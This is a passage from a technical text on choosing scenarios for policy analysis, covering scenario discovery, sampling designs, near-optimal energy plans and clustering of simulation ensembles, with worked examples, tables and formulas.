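| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. The argument for it depends on interpretability and on the analyst's freedom to choose a box from the whole series, because PRIM doesn't have the highest harmonic mean of coverage and density on either shape. On the rectangle, HHCART(D) scores 82%, PRIM 79% and CART 77%. On the barbell, both trees score 83% and PRIM 79%. HHCART(D) describes the barbell with a single region, but that region takes four inequalities, each combining both variables. With more variables, a rule might add up multiples of economic growth,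 the fuel price and investment risk, which few ministers could interpret.

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015) describes two behavioural experiments in which users preferred the more accurate and simpler descriptions that come from rotating the axes, but mainly when the combined variables were similar in concept. Users might therefore accept a slanted rule that combines total energy demand with electricity demand, but not one that combines growth with investment risk. Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona (2025), in *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, also tie interpretability to the purpose of the analysis, such as choosing between policies. Ter Horst and colleagues tested HHCART(D) only on two-dimensional shapes and took the result as a reason not to try it on harder ones, so its performance with dozens of inputs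 is still unknown.

### Ten futures and room for two

The pool of ten futures below shows how selecting for policy failure differs from selecting for diversity. The futures lie in the same square, and the policy again fails when fossil energy use exceeds 320 exajoules.

| Future | Position (demand, low-carbon share) | Fossil energy (exajoules) | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 317 | works |
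| 2 | (0.2, 0.9) | 38 | works |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.9) | 64 | works |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.5) | 208 | works |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.4) | 288 | works |
| 6 | (0.6, 0.7) | 154 | works |
| 7 | (0.4, 0.8) | 90 | works |
| 8 | (0.8, 0.1) | 518 | fails |
| 9 | (0.9, 0.2) | 486 | fails |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.3) | 403 | fails |

The three failures share a corner. The box "demand at least 0.8 and low-carbon share at most 0.3" contains all of them and nothing else, so its case coverage and density are both 100 per cent. The analyst can present two futures, and her choice depends on the rule:

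| Rule | Pair chosen | Distance | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance | 1 and 3 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Worst failures | 8 and 9 | 0.14 | 2 |
| Failures only, then greatest distance | 8 and 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| At least one failure, then greatest distance | 2 and 8 | 1.00 | 1 |

The most diverse pair, futures 1 and 3, contains no failure, so a minister who saw only those two would see the policy succeed twice. This is the best argument for choosing by vulnerability. Planners making a decision most need the futures that could change it, and the distance between futures doesn't necessarily indicate which ones those are. Adding a third scenario doesn't reliably solve the problem. The most diverse set of three, measured by the distance between its closest pair, is 1, 2 and 9, which scores 0.81 and includes a failure. But 1, 2 and 3 score 0.80 with no failure, so a slight change of scale could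 make that set the most diverse.

Choosing scenarios by vulnerability also has a weakness, because it depends on one policy and one definition of failure. If the government lowers the limit from 320 to 280 exajoules, futures 1 and 5 fail as well. The five failures now fill the box "low-carbon share at most 0.4", and high demand is no longer part of the description. A different policy could fail in entirely different futures. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, make this objection and add two others. Scenario discovery yields a region containing many futures, so picking a few of them is rather subjective. Scenario discovery also concentrates on severe cases and ignores the variety of futures a policy may face.

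A diverse set can be built without a policy in mind, so it can serve several organisations and test proposals that nobody has made yet. Guivarch and colleagues say this is why the Southeast Asian scenarios from Ha Long, which were meant for many different policy processes, emphasised diversity. They recommend choosing scenarios for diversity when the purpose is to explore what could happen, and for vulnerability when it is to test a candidate decision. That seems right but incomplete, because planners often want to do both with the same few scenarios.

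The last two rules in the table are ways of combining the approaches, and they give very different pairs. If the analyst keeps only failures and then looks for distance, she never leaves the corner. If she asks for at least one failure, she gets a pair almost as far apart as the most diverse one. A single formula covers most of these choices. Let $n$ be the number of failures in the pair $S$, $D$ the distance between its two futures, and $\lambda$ the value of including a failure:

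$$Q(S) = D + \lambda n.$$

The highest-scoring pair is futures 1 and 3 when $\lambda$ is below 0.20, futures 2 and 8 when it is between 0.20 and 0.80, and futures 8 and 10 when it is above 0.80. The analyst can publish these limits, as she could with the weights on her variables, but she can't calculate how much distance to trade for a failure.

### Three African river basins

Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, were the first to join the two approaches. They start from a large number of computer-generated scenarios and use optimisation to find a small set that does well on both vulnerability and diversity. According to Eker and Kwakkel, their criterion for policy relevance is extreme values of the outcomes that would make potential policies vulnerable. For diversity they combine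 two of the measures from the last section, the smallest distance in the set and the mean distance:

$$D_w(S) = (1-w)\,D_{\min}(S) + w\,\bar{D}(S).$$

For the three-scenario sets on a line, with $w$ at 0.5, {0, 0.5, 1} scores 0.58 and {0, 0.05, 1} scores 0.36, although their mean pairwise distances are equal.

Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues applied the method to climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi basins. Climate change could greatly alter the flow of such rivers, and therefore the income from dams and irrigation. The IPCC has published forecasts of hydropower and irrigation revenues in major African basins for 2015–2050, and notes substantial uncertainty for the Zambezi. The forecasts cover 121 climate scenarios, which are too many for an engineer to consider one by one when designing a dam.

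Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues introduced their selection criteria one at a time, to see how each affected the choice of scenarios. The pool of ten futures shows why this is informative. Selecting for distance alone gives futures 1 and 3. Adding a requirement for at least one failure replaces both with futures 2 and 8, because future 2 is the best partner for future 8. Someone who saw only the final pair could not tell that future 2 was chosen because of future 8.

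They conclude that combining the criteria can make scenario selection systematic and transparent. A planner would also want to know whether the selected scenarios lead to better decisions.

Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer (2016), in *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios*, combine the approaches differently, adapting scenario discovery to find several distinct groups of scenarios that lead to the same outcome. In their database, high emissions occur with both fast and slow growth in income per person. A planner who looked only for the largest group could easily miss the other group.

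### Choosing scenarios before looking for policies

Eker and Kwakkel tested whether selecting scenarios carefully leads to more robust policies, which perform acceptably across many futures. In the usual form of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making, an algorithm searches for policies that do well in a single reference scenario, and analysts test only those policies in other futures. They may never test a policy that is slightly worse in the reference scenario but much safer elsewhere. Watson and Kasprzyk therefore proposed in 2017 to search under several scenarios from the regions where policies fail. Eker and Kwakkel also used several scenarios but changed how they were chosen.

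Their test case was the lake problem, a standard exercise about an imaginary town that earns money by releasing phosphorus into a lake. Past a certain threshold, the damage is irreversible. Five inputs are uncertain, among them the natural inflow of phosphorus and the rate at which the lake removes it. Four outcomes matter:

- the peak phosphorus concentration;
- the economic benefit;
- the share of years with abrupt changes in the town's releases;
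- the share of years in which the lake stays below the threshold, which they call reliability.

Eker and Kwakkel combined 500 futures with five random policies, which gave 2,500 runs. They kept the 206 runs that fell in the worse half on all four outcomes. They computed the diversity of every possible set of four runs, more than 72 million sets, using the formula above with $w = 0.5$. They measured distance between outcomes, so two runs with very different inputs but similar outcomes counted as close.

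As a check, they ran PRIM on the same data. It found a box of roughly 312 runs that contained about 203 of the 206 runs (98.5 per cent coverage and 65 per cent density). The four chosen scenarios were consistent with what scenario discovery could have produced, and the diversity rule had determined which points to take from the box.

However, their definition of "policy-relevant" is loose. Because the thresholds are set at the median, half of the runs fall on the bad side of each outcome, however good or bad the results are. One of the four chosen scenarios had low pollution, high reliability and a high economic benefit compared with the other three. Eker and Kwakkel don't recommend the median as a general definition.

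The search found 105 policies under the reference scenario and between 85 and 96 under each of the other four. Eker and Kwakkel discarded every policy with a reliability of 80 per cent or less, which left 13 from the reference scenario and 37 from the other four combined. They tested each remaining policy in 1,000 further futures. The 37 policies offered a wider range of trade-offs, and many were more robust than the 13 on everything except peak pollution.

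The more revealing comparison was with four scenarios picked at random from the 2,500 runs, which led to 53 policies after the same filter. Eker and Kwakkel counted how many policies in each group were in the better half for robustness on all four outcomes. Each group had one such policy by a measure that rewards a good average with little variation, and two by maximum regret, the largest shortfall from the best available policy in any future. The careful selection produced the same number of good policies as the random one, but in a smaller group, so the proportion was higher. In this case, most of the benefit seems to have come from using several scenarios, however they were chosen. The result comes from one random draw and one simple model, so it can't show that selection never matters, and Eker and Kwakkel suspect that features of the lake model explain it. Still, anyone proposing an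 elaborate selection method should compare it with a random choice.

### When a different set changes the decision

Scenarios can also affect a decision later on, when planners compare policies they already have. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, studied this stage with the same lake. They took 4,611 policies and 300 scenario sets, each with 20 to 100 scenarios, for a total of 18,000 scenarios. The sets had three kinds of layout:

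- "diverse" sets, with scenarios clustered around four distant points, much as researchers run many climate models for each of the four RCPs;
- "targeted" sets, which ran from the worst conditions to the best;
- "uniform" sets, which covered the whole input space evenly.

For three outcomes, McPhail and colleagues calculated each policy's robustness with 11 different measures, from its worst result to its average to its best.

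They then asked how far two layouts agreed on the ranking of the policies. Their measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of policies and checks whether both layouts put the same one ahead. With $C$ pairs in agreement, $E$ in disagreement and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - E}{C + E}.$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Four policies form six pairs, so if just one pair changes order between two layouts, $\tau$ is 4/6, or 0.67. McPhail and colleagues used a version that adjusts for ties.

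The robustness values depended heavily on the layout of the scenarios, often differing by more than 10 per cent between layouts. The clustered sets differed most from the others, because four clusters can miss whole levels of performance when the lake has a sharp threshold. The number of scenarios usually mattered less than their placement. But the policy rankings hardly changed, so a planner who wanted only the most robust policy would usually have made a similar choice whichever layout was used.

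Rankings could change, however, when the robustness measure described the shape of the distribution of results, such as its skewness. They also changed when planners judged reliability by the best case. Almost every policy reaches 100 per cent reliability in some favourable future, so nearly all of them tie and small differences reorder the list.

The ranking result is reassuring only for planners who already have a good list of policies. All 4,611 policies came from searches under a single reference scenario, the practice that Eker and Kwakkel criticise, and ranking them cannot reveal policies that the searches missed. Planners who need an absolute figure, such as a guarantee of 95 per cent reliability, should also worry about the large differences in robustness values.

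Other cases show that rankings can depend on the scenarios. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2012 airport planning study in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (*Earth's Future*, 2020) reports that the robustness rankings of water users differed between ways of sampling the future. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examines reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, where the search for robust designs gave importantly different results under different groups of climate scenarios. Planners who trust different climate models could therefore choose different designs for the same river.

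## Sampling and searching a model's range of outcomes

Diversity measures and scenario discovery both select from an ensemble, so they cannot pick a future that nobody simulated. Modellers can fill an ensemble either by spreading their runs evenly over the model's inputs or by steering new runs towards results they have not yet seen.

### Filling the input space

The simplest plan is a grid. The energy analyst could take five levels of demand and five low-carbon shares and run all 25 combinations. With $k$ levels per variable and $n$ variables, she needs $k^n$ runs, so ten levels take 100 runs for two variables, 100,000 for five and 10 billion for ten. A grid also repeats each level of a variable across many runs. If the low-carbon share had no effect on the result, she would learn about only five levels of demand from her 25 runs.

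Latin hypercube sampling avoids this repetition. For $N$ runs, the analyst divides each variable's range into $N$ equal intervals and uses every interval exactly once. A design with five runs and two variables takes three steps:

1. She divides both rescaled variables into five intervals, with midpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. She lists the midpoints for demand in order.
3. She shuffles the midpoints for the low-carbon share and pairs them with the demand values.

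(Software usually draws a random point inside each interval instead of taking the midpoint.) The table compares a good shuffle with an unlucky one.

| Demand | Share, good shuffle | Fossil energy (exajoules) | Share, unlucky shuffle | Fossil energy (exajoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 246 | 0.1 | 317 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 42 | 0.3 | 291 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 | 0.5 | 240 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 490 | 0.7 | 163 |
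| 0.9 | 0.7 | 182 | 0.9 | 61 |

Both designs are valid Latin hypercubes, but the unlucky one puts every run on a diagonal and leaves two corners of the square empty. Its coverage radius is 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the good shuffle. It also contains no run above 320 exajoules, the level at which the policy fails.

With Latin hypercube sampling, the number of runs does not depend on the number of variables, which explains much of the method's popularity. Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt used it in *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty* to explore two models of the copper market across wide ranges of assumptions. But it guarantees an even spread only for each variable separately. Splitting each of ten variables into a low half and a high half gives 1,024 combinations, so a design with 1,000 runs must miss at least 24.

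Low-discrepancy sequences reduce such gaps. Discrepancy is the largest mismatch between a box's share of the points and its share of the space. With $n(a,b)$ for the number of points with $d$ below $a$ and $s$ below $b$, it is

$$D^*_N = \sup_{a,b} \left| \frac{n(a,b)}{N} - ab \right|.$$

The good shuffle scores 0.25 and the diagonal 0.35. For a single variable, one low-discrepancy sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, with each new point landing in one of the widest remaining gaps. Sobol sequences extend the idea to many variables. The analyst can stop a sequence early or continue it later, whereas a Latin hypercube fixes the number of runs in advance.

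A maximin design places the points to maximise $D_{\min}$, the distance between the closest pair of inputs. Five points in a square go to the corners and the centre, so they test only three levels of each variable. A common compromise is to search the Latin hypercubes for the one with the largest $D_{\min}$. In the five-run example, there are 120 ways to pair the midpoints, and none gives a larger $D_{\min}$ than the good shuffle's 0.45.

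### Even inputs, bunched outputs

Sampling the inputs evenly does not guarantee evenly spread results. If the energy analyst spreads 1,000 runs evenly over the square, about 139 fall in the lowest tenth of the output range and only about 10 in the highest. This happens because fossil energy use is a product that approaches its maximum only when demand is near its highest level and the low-carbon share is near its lowest.

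More complex models can produce some results only in a tiny part of the input space. If that part makes up a share $p$ of the whole, the chance that $N$ random runs include at least one such result is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If an outcome occurs in one run in a million, 100,000 random runs have a less than 10 per cent chance of producing it. More runs would help, but an analyst can often do better by using the results of early runs to choose later ones.

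### Steering runs towards new results

Islam and Pruyt (2016), in *Scenario generation using adaptive sampling*, argue that a fixed sample of the inputs may never reveal everything a model can do. Their adaptive method chooses samples according to the model's outputs, and they describe the dynamic complexity of each simulated path by its "roughness". They demonstrate the method on a model of resource scarcity. An earlier conference paper, *Adaptive sampling to explore the behavioral spectrum of system dynamics models*, reports that adaptive sampling found more kinds of behaviour than random sampling in a model of metal scarcity. In *On generating and exploring the behavior space of complex models* (2015), a classification phase follows the search, so analysts can choose runs typical in both behaviour and inputs.

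Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015), in *Beyond Corroboration*, give a simpler procedure called Pattern Space Exploration. The modeller chooses two or three outputs and divides the output space into cells. An evolutionary algorithm then looks for runs that land in cells with few or no earlier runs:

1. It draws random inputs, runs the model and counts how many results land in each cell.
2. It picks two runs at random and keeps the one from the less visited cell. It does this twice to get two "parents".
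3. It mixes the parents' inputs, changes them slightly and runs the model again.
4. It adds the new result to the count, keeps one run per cell and returns to the second step.

The algorithm only counts visits to cells, so the modeller doesn't have to define a distance between unrelated outputs, but she must still choose the cell sizes, which determine when two results count as different.

Chérel and colleagues tested Pattern Space Exploration on a model of flocking birds with five uncertain inputs and three outputs: the size of the largest flock, its speed and how much the birds move relative to one another. They compared it with a grid, a Latin hypercube and a Sobol sequence, using up to 100,000 input combinations for each method and running every combination 100 times. Pattern Space Exploration found all five known types of flocking. It also found many patterns that the other methods didn't,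 and missed few of the patterns they found. The Latin hypercube and Sobol samples had trouble finding fast flocks that were contracting.

Chérel and colleagues' second test used MARIUS, a model of 1,145 Soviet cities from 1959 to 1989 with eight uncertain inputs. One run takes about 40 seconds, so a grid with ten levels per input would take about 127 years on one processor. They made roughly 36 million runs in a week on 5,000 processors. They found 4,555 patterns of population change and inequality in city size, with no new ones in about the last 22 million runs.

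Even such a long pause does not prove that the search is complete. Chérel and colleagues point out that there may be no patterns left to find, or that the remaining ones may be very hard to reach. The number of patterns found therefore can't be converted into a percentage of the space covered, because the total number of patterns is unknown.

Newer methods need fewer model runs because they train a fast approximation of the model and use it to choose the next inputs, as *Mapping Complex Agent-Based Model Parameter Spaces Using Metamodels and Mixed Adaptive Sampling* (2025) describes.

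Analysts can also search for different endings when the scenarios are narratives. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses automated planning, in which software looks for sequences of events that lead to a given situation. It counts two scenarios as different if they end in different narratives on the analyst's drivers. Its conflict set, which started from six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events, put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. These included all three pairs that went to war by 1 January 2026. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three about 2 per cent of the time. But Abdelwahed and colleagues published the result after the wars had begun, and knowing about them may have influenced their choice of countries and events.

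### Very different plans at nearly the same cost

In one special case, energy modellers can measure how much remains unexplored. Many of their models calculate the cheapest energy system that meets demand. That system may be politically impossible, so modellers also look for systems that cost slightly more but differ greatly in technology. They call this "modelling to generate alternatives".

Let $x$ be a complete plan, $c$ the vector of costs, $v^*$ the lowest possible total cost and $\epsilon$ the extra cost that planners would accept. A plan is near-optimal if it meets all the technical constraints and

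$$c^{T}x \le (1+\epsilon)\,v^*.$$

Modellers usually reduce each plan to a few quantities $z$, such as total wind capacity, and solve the model for the near-optimal plan that goes furthest in a given direction. The direction might be as much wind as possible, or a random mix of more solar and less gas. Each run takes about as long as solving the original model, and most methods stop after a set number of runs.

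The search is easier than for the flocking model because most of these energy models are linear, so any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also feasible and near-optimal. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) first maps the boundary, then uses this property to generate many designs within seconds, all within 10 per cent of the lowest cost.

Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, use the same property to bound what a search may have missed. They keep an inner region $I$, which holds all mixtures of the plans found so far, and an outer region $O$, which is certain to contain every near-optimal plan. The true set of plans lies between them. The largest gap is

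$$d = \max_{z \in O}\,\min_{y \in I}\,\lVert z-y \rVert_\infty,$$

where the double bars stand for the largest difference on any single quantity. The formula has the same form as the coverage radius, with mixtures of plans in place of individual scenarios. At each step, the algorithm takes the outer point furthest from the inner region and looks for the nearest near-optimal plan. It adds that plan to the inner region and, if the outer point was not itself near-optimal, cuts it off. It stops when the gap is small enough.

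On a model of Switzerland in 2050 with six power technologies, ORACLE reduced the gap to 1 gigawatt in 30 iterations and to 0.1 gigawatts in 144. None of the five other methods reached 1 gigawatt in 200 iterations. One of them missed a design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, and the closest design it found had a lot of wind and no solar. A planner who relied on that method could have concluded that the moderate mix was too expensive.

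The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much of the space the better competing methods missed. Three methods that use random directions found inner regions with nearly the same volume as ORACLE's, so they had found most of the space. Their gaps stayed large mainly because their outer regions were too loose to show this. However, Turan and colleagues confirmed that these inner regions were further from the true boundary than the tolerance allowed.

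ORACLE's search for the furthest outer point becomes slow as plans accumulate. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) proved in *G-ORACLE* that this point is always a corner of the outer region, so the algorithm needs to check only the corners. On a model of the European power system, the original search took more than eight hours at iteration 94, while the G-ORACLE search never took more than seven seconds. After 247 iterations, the gap had fallen to 4 per cent of each technology's range.

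The ranges are wide. Among plans within 5 per cent of the lowest cost, fixed solar panels vary from 184 to 1,290 gigawatts and batteries from 0 to 2,336 gigawatt-hours. Under this model's assumptions, every such plan needs at least 236 gigawatts of onshore wind. But a planner can't freely combine the limits of these ranges, because building the most solar may rule out building the most wind.

All these plans share one set of assumptions about demand and prices, so they show the range of possible decisions more than the range of outside conditions. They can represent some uncertainty about costs, since a plan that is slightly too expensive today might become the cheapest if one technology's price fell. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) adds that near-optimal plans do not necessarily reflect what stakeholders care about, because the modellers choose the quantities on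 which the plans differ. Most methods also return extremes. In *Generating Evenly Distributed Near-Optimal Investment Alternatives for Large-Scale Power Systems*, Le Blansch developed an evolutionary algorithm that also searches for compromises in the interior of the near-optimal space, but with many investment variables its plans still drifted towards the boundary.

### Four scenarios from the edge

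After exploring a model's outputs, an analyst still has to choose a handful of scenarios. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) combines exploration and selection in one method and compares it with three others. Steinmann's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Resilience under Deep Uncertainty* (2024), gives the formulas and results of an earlier version.

The method first uses an optimisation algorithm to look for the outer edge of the possible results. On the upper part of this edge, no run can score higher on one output without scoring lower on another. On the lower part, no run can score lower on one output without scoring higher on another. Steinmann calls the two parts together the Pareto hull. The method then tries every set of four points on the hull and keeps the set with the largest total distance between its points.

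The test case was Schelling's segregation model, in which two groups of agents live on a grid. Agents move if they have too few neighbours from their own group. The two inputs are the number of similar neighbours agents want and how full the grid is. Steinmann measured two outputs: "happiness", the share of agents who have enough similar neighbours, and the number of separate single-group patches.

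He rescaled both outputs to run from 0 to 1 and scored each set of scenarios on three criteria. Diversity uses the straight-line distance $D$ between scenarios, measured on the two rescaled outputs $x$ and $y$. Plausibility depends on the distance from a scenario $S_1$ to the nearest result $B$ in a large sample $R$ of model runs:

$$P(S_1)=\frac{1}{\min_{B\in R} D(S_1,B)+1}.$$

Comprehensiveness is the area of the polygon formed by the scenarios, taken in order around its edge:

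$$A(S)=\frac{1}{2}\left|\sum_{i} S_{i,x}\,(S_{i+1,y}-S_{i-1,y})\right|.$$

Steinmann reported this area as a percentage of the area inside the Pareto hull.

| Method | Source of the four scenarios | Area covered | Rank for diversity | Rank for plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario search | Most distant points on the hull | Just over 105% | 1 | 3 |
| Generic archetypes | Guessed low and high outputs | Almost 80% | 3 | 4 |
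| Clustering | Centres of four groups of similar runs | About 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Two-by-two matrix | Corners of the input space | Under 20% | 4 | 1 |

Scenario search came first overall, whether Steinmann added the ranks or multiplied them.

A set can cover more than 100 per cent because the polygon's straight sides can enclose area outside the hull where the hull bends inward. For example, a square with sides of length 1 and a triangular dent 0.1 deep along one whole side has an area of 0.95. Four scenarios at its corners enclose an area of 1, including the dent, so they score 105 per cent. In Schelling's model, the hull bends inward where there are many patches and little happiness.

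A score above 100 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the set encloses every possible result. A polygon that covers only 90 per cent of the hull could get the same score if it also covers enough area outside the hull. This is a concern here because the upper edge is S-shaped and probably bulges beyond the polygon in places. The hull also missed some of the results in the sample of runs. A safer measure would count only the part of the polygon inside the hull, so the score could never exceed 100 per cent.

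### How much the comparison proves

Scenario search does well on two of the three criteria by design, because choosing points on the edge produces a large polygon and maximising total distance produces high diversity. Clustering takes the centres of groups, so its scenarios lie further in and enclose a smaller area. Clustering might have done better if Steinmann had measured coverage by the distance from each possible result to its nearest scenario. In the energy square, for example, the inner set had half the coverage radius of the corner set.

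Total distance can also be high even when a set contains near-duplicates. This was not a problem here, because five of the six distances between the chosen scenarios were roughly equal and the sixth was longer.

The plausibility score separates the methods only weakly. A scenario 0.1 away from the nearest scenario the model produced still scores 0.91, and the lowest possible score is 0.41. Three of the methods scored about equally well, so the ranking exaggerates a very small difference between first and third place, which was unfair to scenario search.

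The results for the other methods are more informative, because the scoring did not guarantee them. Three of the four matrix scenarios had very little happiness and few patches, and two were almost identical. Planners who combine high and low values of drivers in a workshop could make the same mistake and, without a model, not notice it. Three of the four archetypes were outcomes the model could not produce, including one with both high happiness and many patches. Without that scenario, the archetypes' coverage drops from almost 80 per cent to around 50.

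The comparison doesn't include a simpler method with the same aim, so it can't show how much the optimisation's extra computing gained. Steinmann had already made a Latin hypercube sample of 3,000 input combinations for the clustering method, and he could have picked the four most distant results from it. The optimisation used 10,000 evaluations. He suggests that an outline drawn around an ordinary sample would probably come close to the hull with a fraction of the computing, but would miss the most extreme results.

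One model with two outputs is also a narrow basis for a general claim, and the area measure does not extend well to more outputs. With three outputs, four scenarios can enclose at most a third of a cube. With four outputs, they enclose no volume, however far apart they are, so an analyst would need more scenarios or a different measure.

Finally, the test measured plausibility only against the model that had produced the scenarios. Steinmann accepts that a future his measure rejects could still occur if the model is wrong. The measure could also accept an implausible future, because a search for the edge of a model's range also finds outcomes caused by the model's errors. In some of the most extreme patterns from MARIUS, the cities lost more than half their population within 30 years. Chérel and colleagues treated those patterns as evidence against the model's assumptions, but a method that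 selects scenarios from the edge could include them.

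## Grouping large ensembles into representative scenarios

Scenarios from the edge of a model's range are unusual by design, but many planners need typical ones. Clustering sorts an ensemble into groups of similar runs and keeps a representative scenario from each. In Steinmann's comparison of four methods, clustering covered only about 40 per cent of the possible results.

### Nine futures in two or three groups

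Suppose the energy analyst has nine new futures in the same square as before. Her policy again fails when fossil energy use exceeds 320 exajoules.

| Future | Position (demand, low-carbon share) | Fossil energy (exajoules) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.9) | 35 |
| B | (0.2, 0.8) | 77 |
| C | (0.3, 0.7) | 125 |
| D | (0.5, 0.4) | 288 |
| E | (0.6, 0.5) | 256 |
| F | (0.6, 0.4) | 307 |
| G | (0.6, 0.3) | 358 |
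| H | (0.7, 0.4) | 326 |
| I | (1.0, 0.1) | 576 |

She has already chosen her variables and rescaled them by their ranges. The other common way to rescale a variable is to subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. The two methods can give the variables different relative weights, so the choice between them can probably affect the grouping, although Sangadiev, Gonzalez-Castellanos and Pozo (2022) write in *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods* that, in principle, the choice between such methods should not.

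With straight-line distance, the usual grouping method is k-means, where $k$ is the number of groups:

1. The analyst picks $k$ starting centres, for example $k$ of the futures.
2. She assigns every future to its nearest centre.
3. She moves each centre to the average position of its group.
4. She repeats the second and third steps until no future changes group.

The aim is to make the groups as tight as possible. With $\mu_g$ for the centre of group $C_g$, k-means tries to minimise

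$$W = \sum_{g=1}^{k}\,\sum_{x \in C_g} \lVert x-\mu_g \rVert^2.$$

If she asks for two groups and starts from A and H, she gets A–C and D–I, with $W$ at 0.29. If she starts from D and I, the procedure stops with I alone and the other eight futures together, even though $W$ is higher, at 0.68. Software therefore tries several starts and keeps the tightest grouping. Here, the looser grouping separates I, the future with by far the highest fossil energy use, from the rest.

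To choose the number of groups, she can compare the best $W$ for each. It is 1.13 for one group, 0.29 for two, 0.08 for three and 0.05 for four. Adding groups never worsens the best fit, so she looks for the point where the gains level off, called the elbow. Here it is at three groups: A–C, D–H, and I by itself. If she has room for only two scenarios, I falls into the larger group and has no scenario of its own.

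She still needs a representative for that group. Its centre is at (0.67, 0.35), which is not one of her nine futures. One common choice is the future closest to the centre, which is H. Another is the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others, which is F. The policy fails in H and works in F, so whether the minister sees a failure depends on a technical choice that few readers would notice. The minister would not learn about I from either future.

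Analysts often weight each representative by its group's share of the ensemble, here one third and two thirds. Weighted this way, the group centres reproduce the ensemble's average demand of 604 exajoules exactly, while the real futures B and H give 613. Some power-system modellers rescale the members they select to correct larger errors of this kind.

### Grouping whole trajectories

So far we have treated each future as a single point, but two futures can reach the same end point by very different routes. Steinmann and colleagues grouped whole trajectories in their 2024 study of a fictional protest movement. They ran a simulation 1,000 times with different inputs and tracked the number of protests and the number of experienced protesters.

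Straight-line distance works badly when similar events happen at different times in different runs, because it compares the runs moment by moment. Suppose one run has 0, 10, 0 and 0 protests in four successive weeks, a second has 0, 0, 10 and 0, and a third has none. The first run is 14.1 from the second but only 10 from the third, so a burst of protest counts as closer to no protest than to the same burst a week later. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the time axis to line up similar shapes before it adds up the differences. With this method, the distance between the first two runs is 0, and the third is still 10 from each of them.

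The drawback is that timing no longer has much effect on how scenarios are grouped. That suits a study of how protest movements behave, but it would be a poor choice for a planner who needs to know whether emissions fall before or after 2040. Sangadiev and colleagues found no general rule for choosing between similarity in timing and similarity in shape.

Steinmann and colleagues used k-means with this distance and chose five groups, partly because Lord and colleagues recommend four to six scenarios. They then used PRIM to look for the input region that produces each group.

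| Group | Runs | Course of the protests | Case coverage of region | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 314 | Intense burst, lull, then a return to similar levels | 67% | 82% |
| Hidden threat | 82 | Few protests, but a large core of experienced protesters | 61% | 76% |
| Intensity | 70 | High activity throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Indifference | 183 | Small initial spike, then little activity | 30% | 81% |
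| Flickering | 351 | Repeated small revivals | 56% | 81% |

The second outcome, the number of experienced protesters, was useful because it separates Hidden threat from Indifference. Both scenarios have few protests, and without this number an analyst would not see that one of the movements could escalate.

The input regions are less convincing. The smallest group, Intensity, is the hardest to describe, since nearly three quarters of the runs in its region belong to other groups. Also, 321 of the 1,000 runs lie outside all five regions. Steinmann and colleagues point out that these runs don't behave unusually. They each belong to one of the five groups, but their inputs are hard to tell apart from those of other groups. A planner can therefore trust the five descriptions of what might happen more than the explanations of what would cause it.

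### Keeping the shape of the whole ensemble

Engineers who schedule power plants or reservoirs often start with hundreds of weather or demand scenarios, each with a probability. Optimising over all of them would take too long, so scenario reduction keeps a few and gives them new probabilities that bring their distribution as close as possible to the full ensemble's.

Ziel (2020), in *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction*, proposes measuring closeness with the energy distance. Let $Y$ be a scenario drawn at random from the full ensemble and $X$ one drawn from the reduced set, both according to their weights. With $Y'$ and $X'$ for second, independent draws from the same sets, the distance is

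$$d_E(X,Y) = 2\,E\lVert X-Y \rVert - E\lVert X-X' \rVert - E\lVert Y-Y' \rVert,$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all draws. (Ziel's own version is half of this, which makes no difference to the ranking.) The first term measures how far apart the two sets are, and the others subtract the spread within each. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Most earlier studies use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. When the analyst drops a scenario, all of its probability goes to the nearest scenario she keeps.

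To see how a rare future affects the two distances, suppose nine of ten runs end at 0 and one ends at 1.

| Reduced set | Energy distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, at 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Scenarios at 0 and 1, equal weights | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Scenarios at 0 and 1, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

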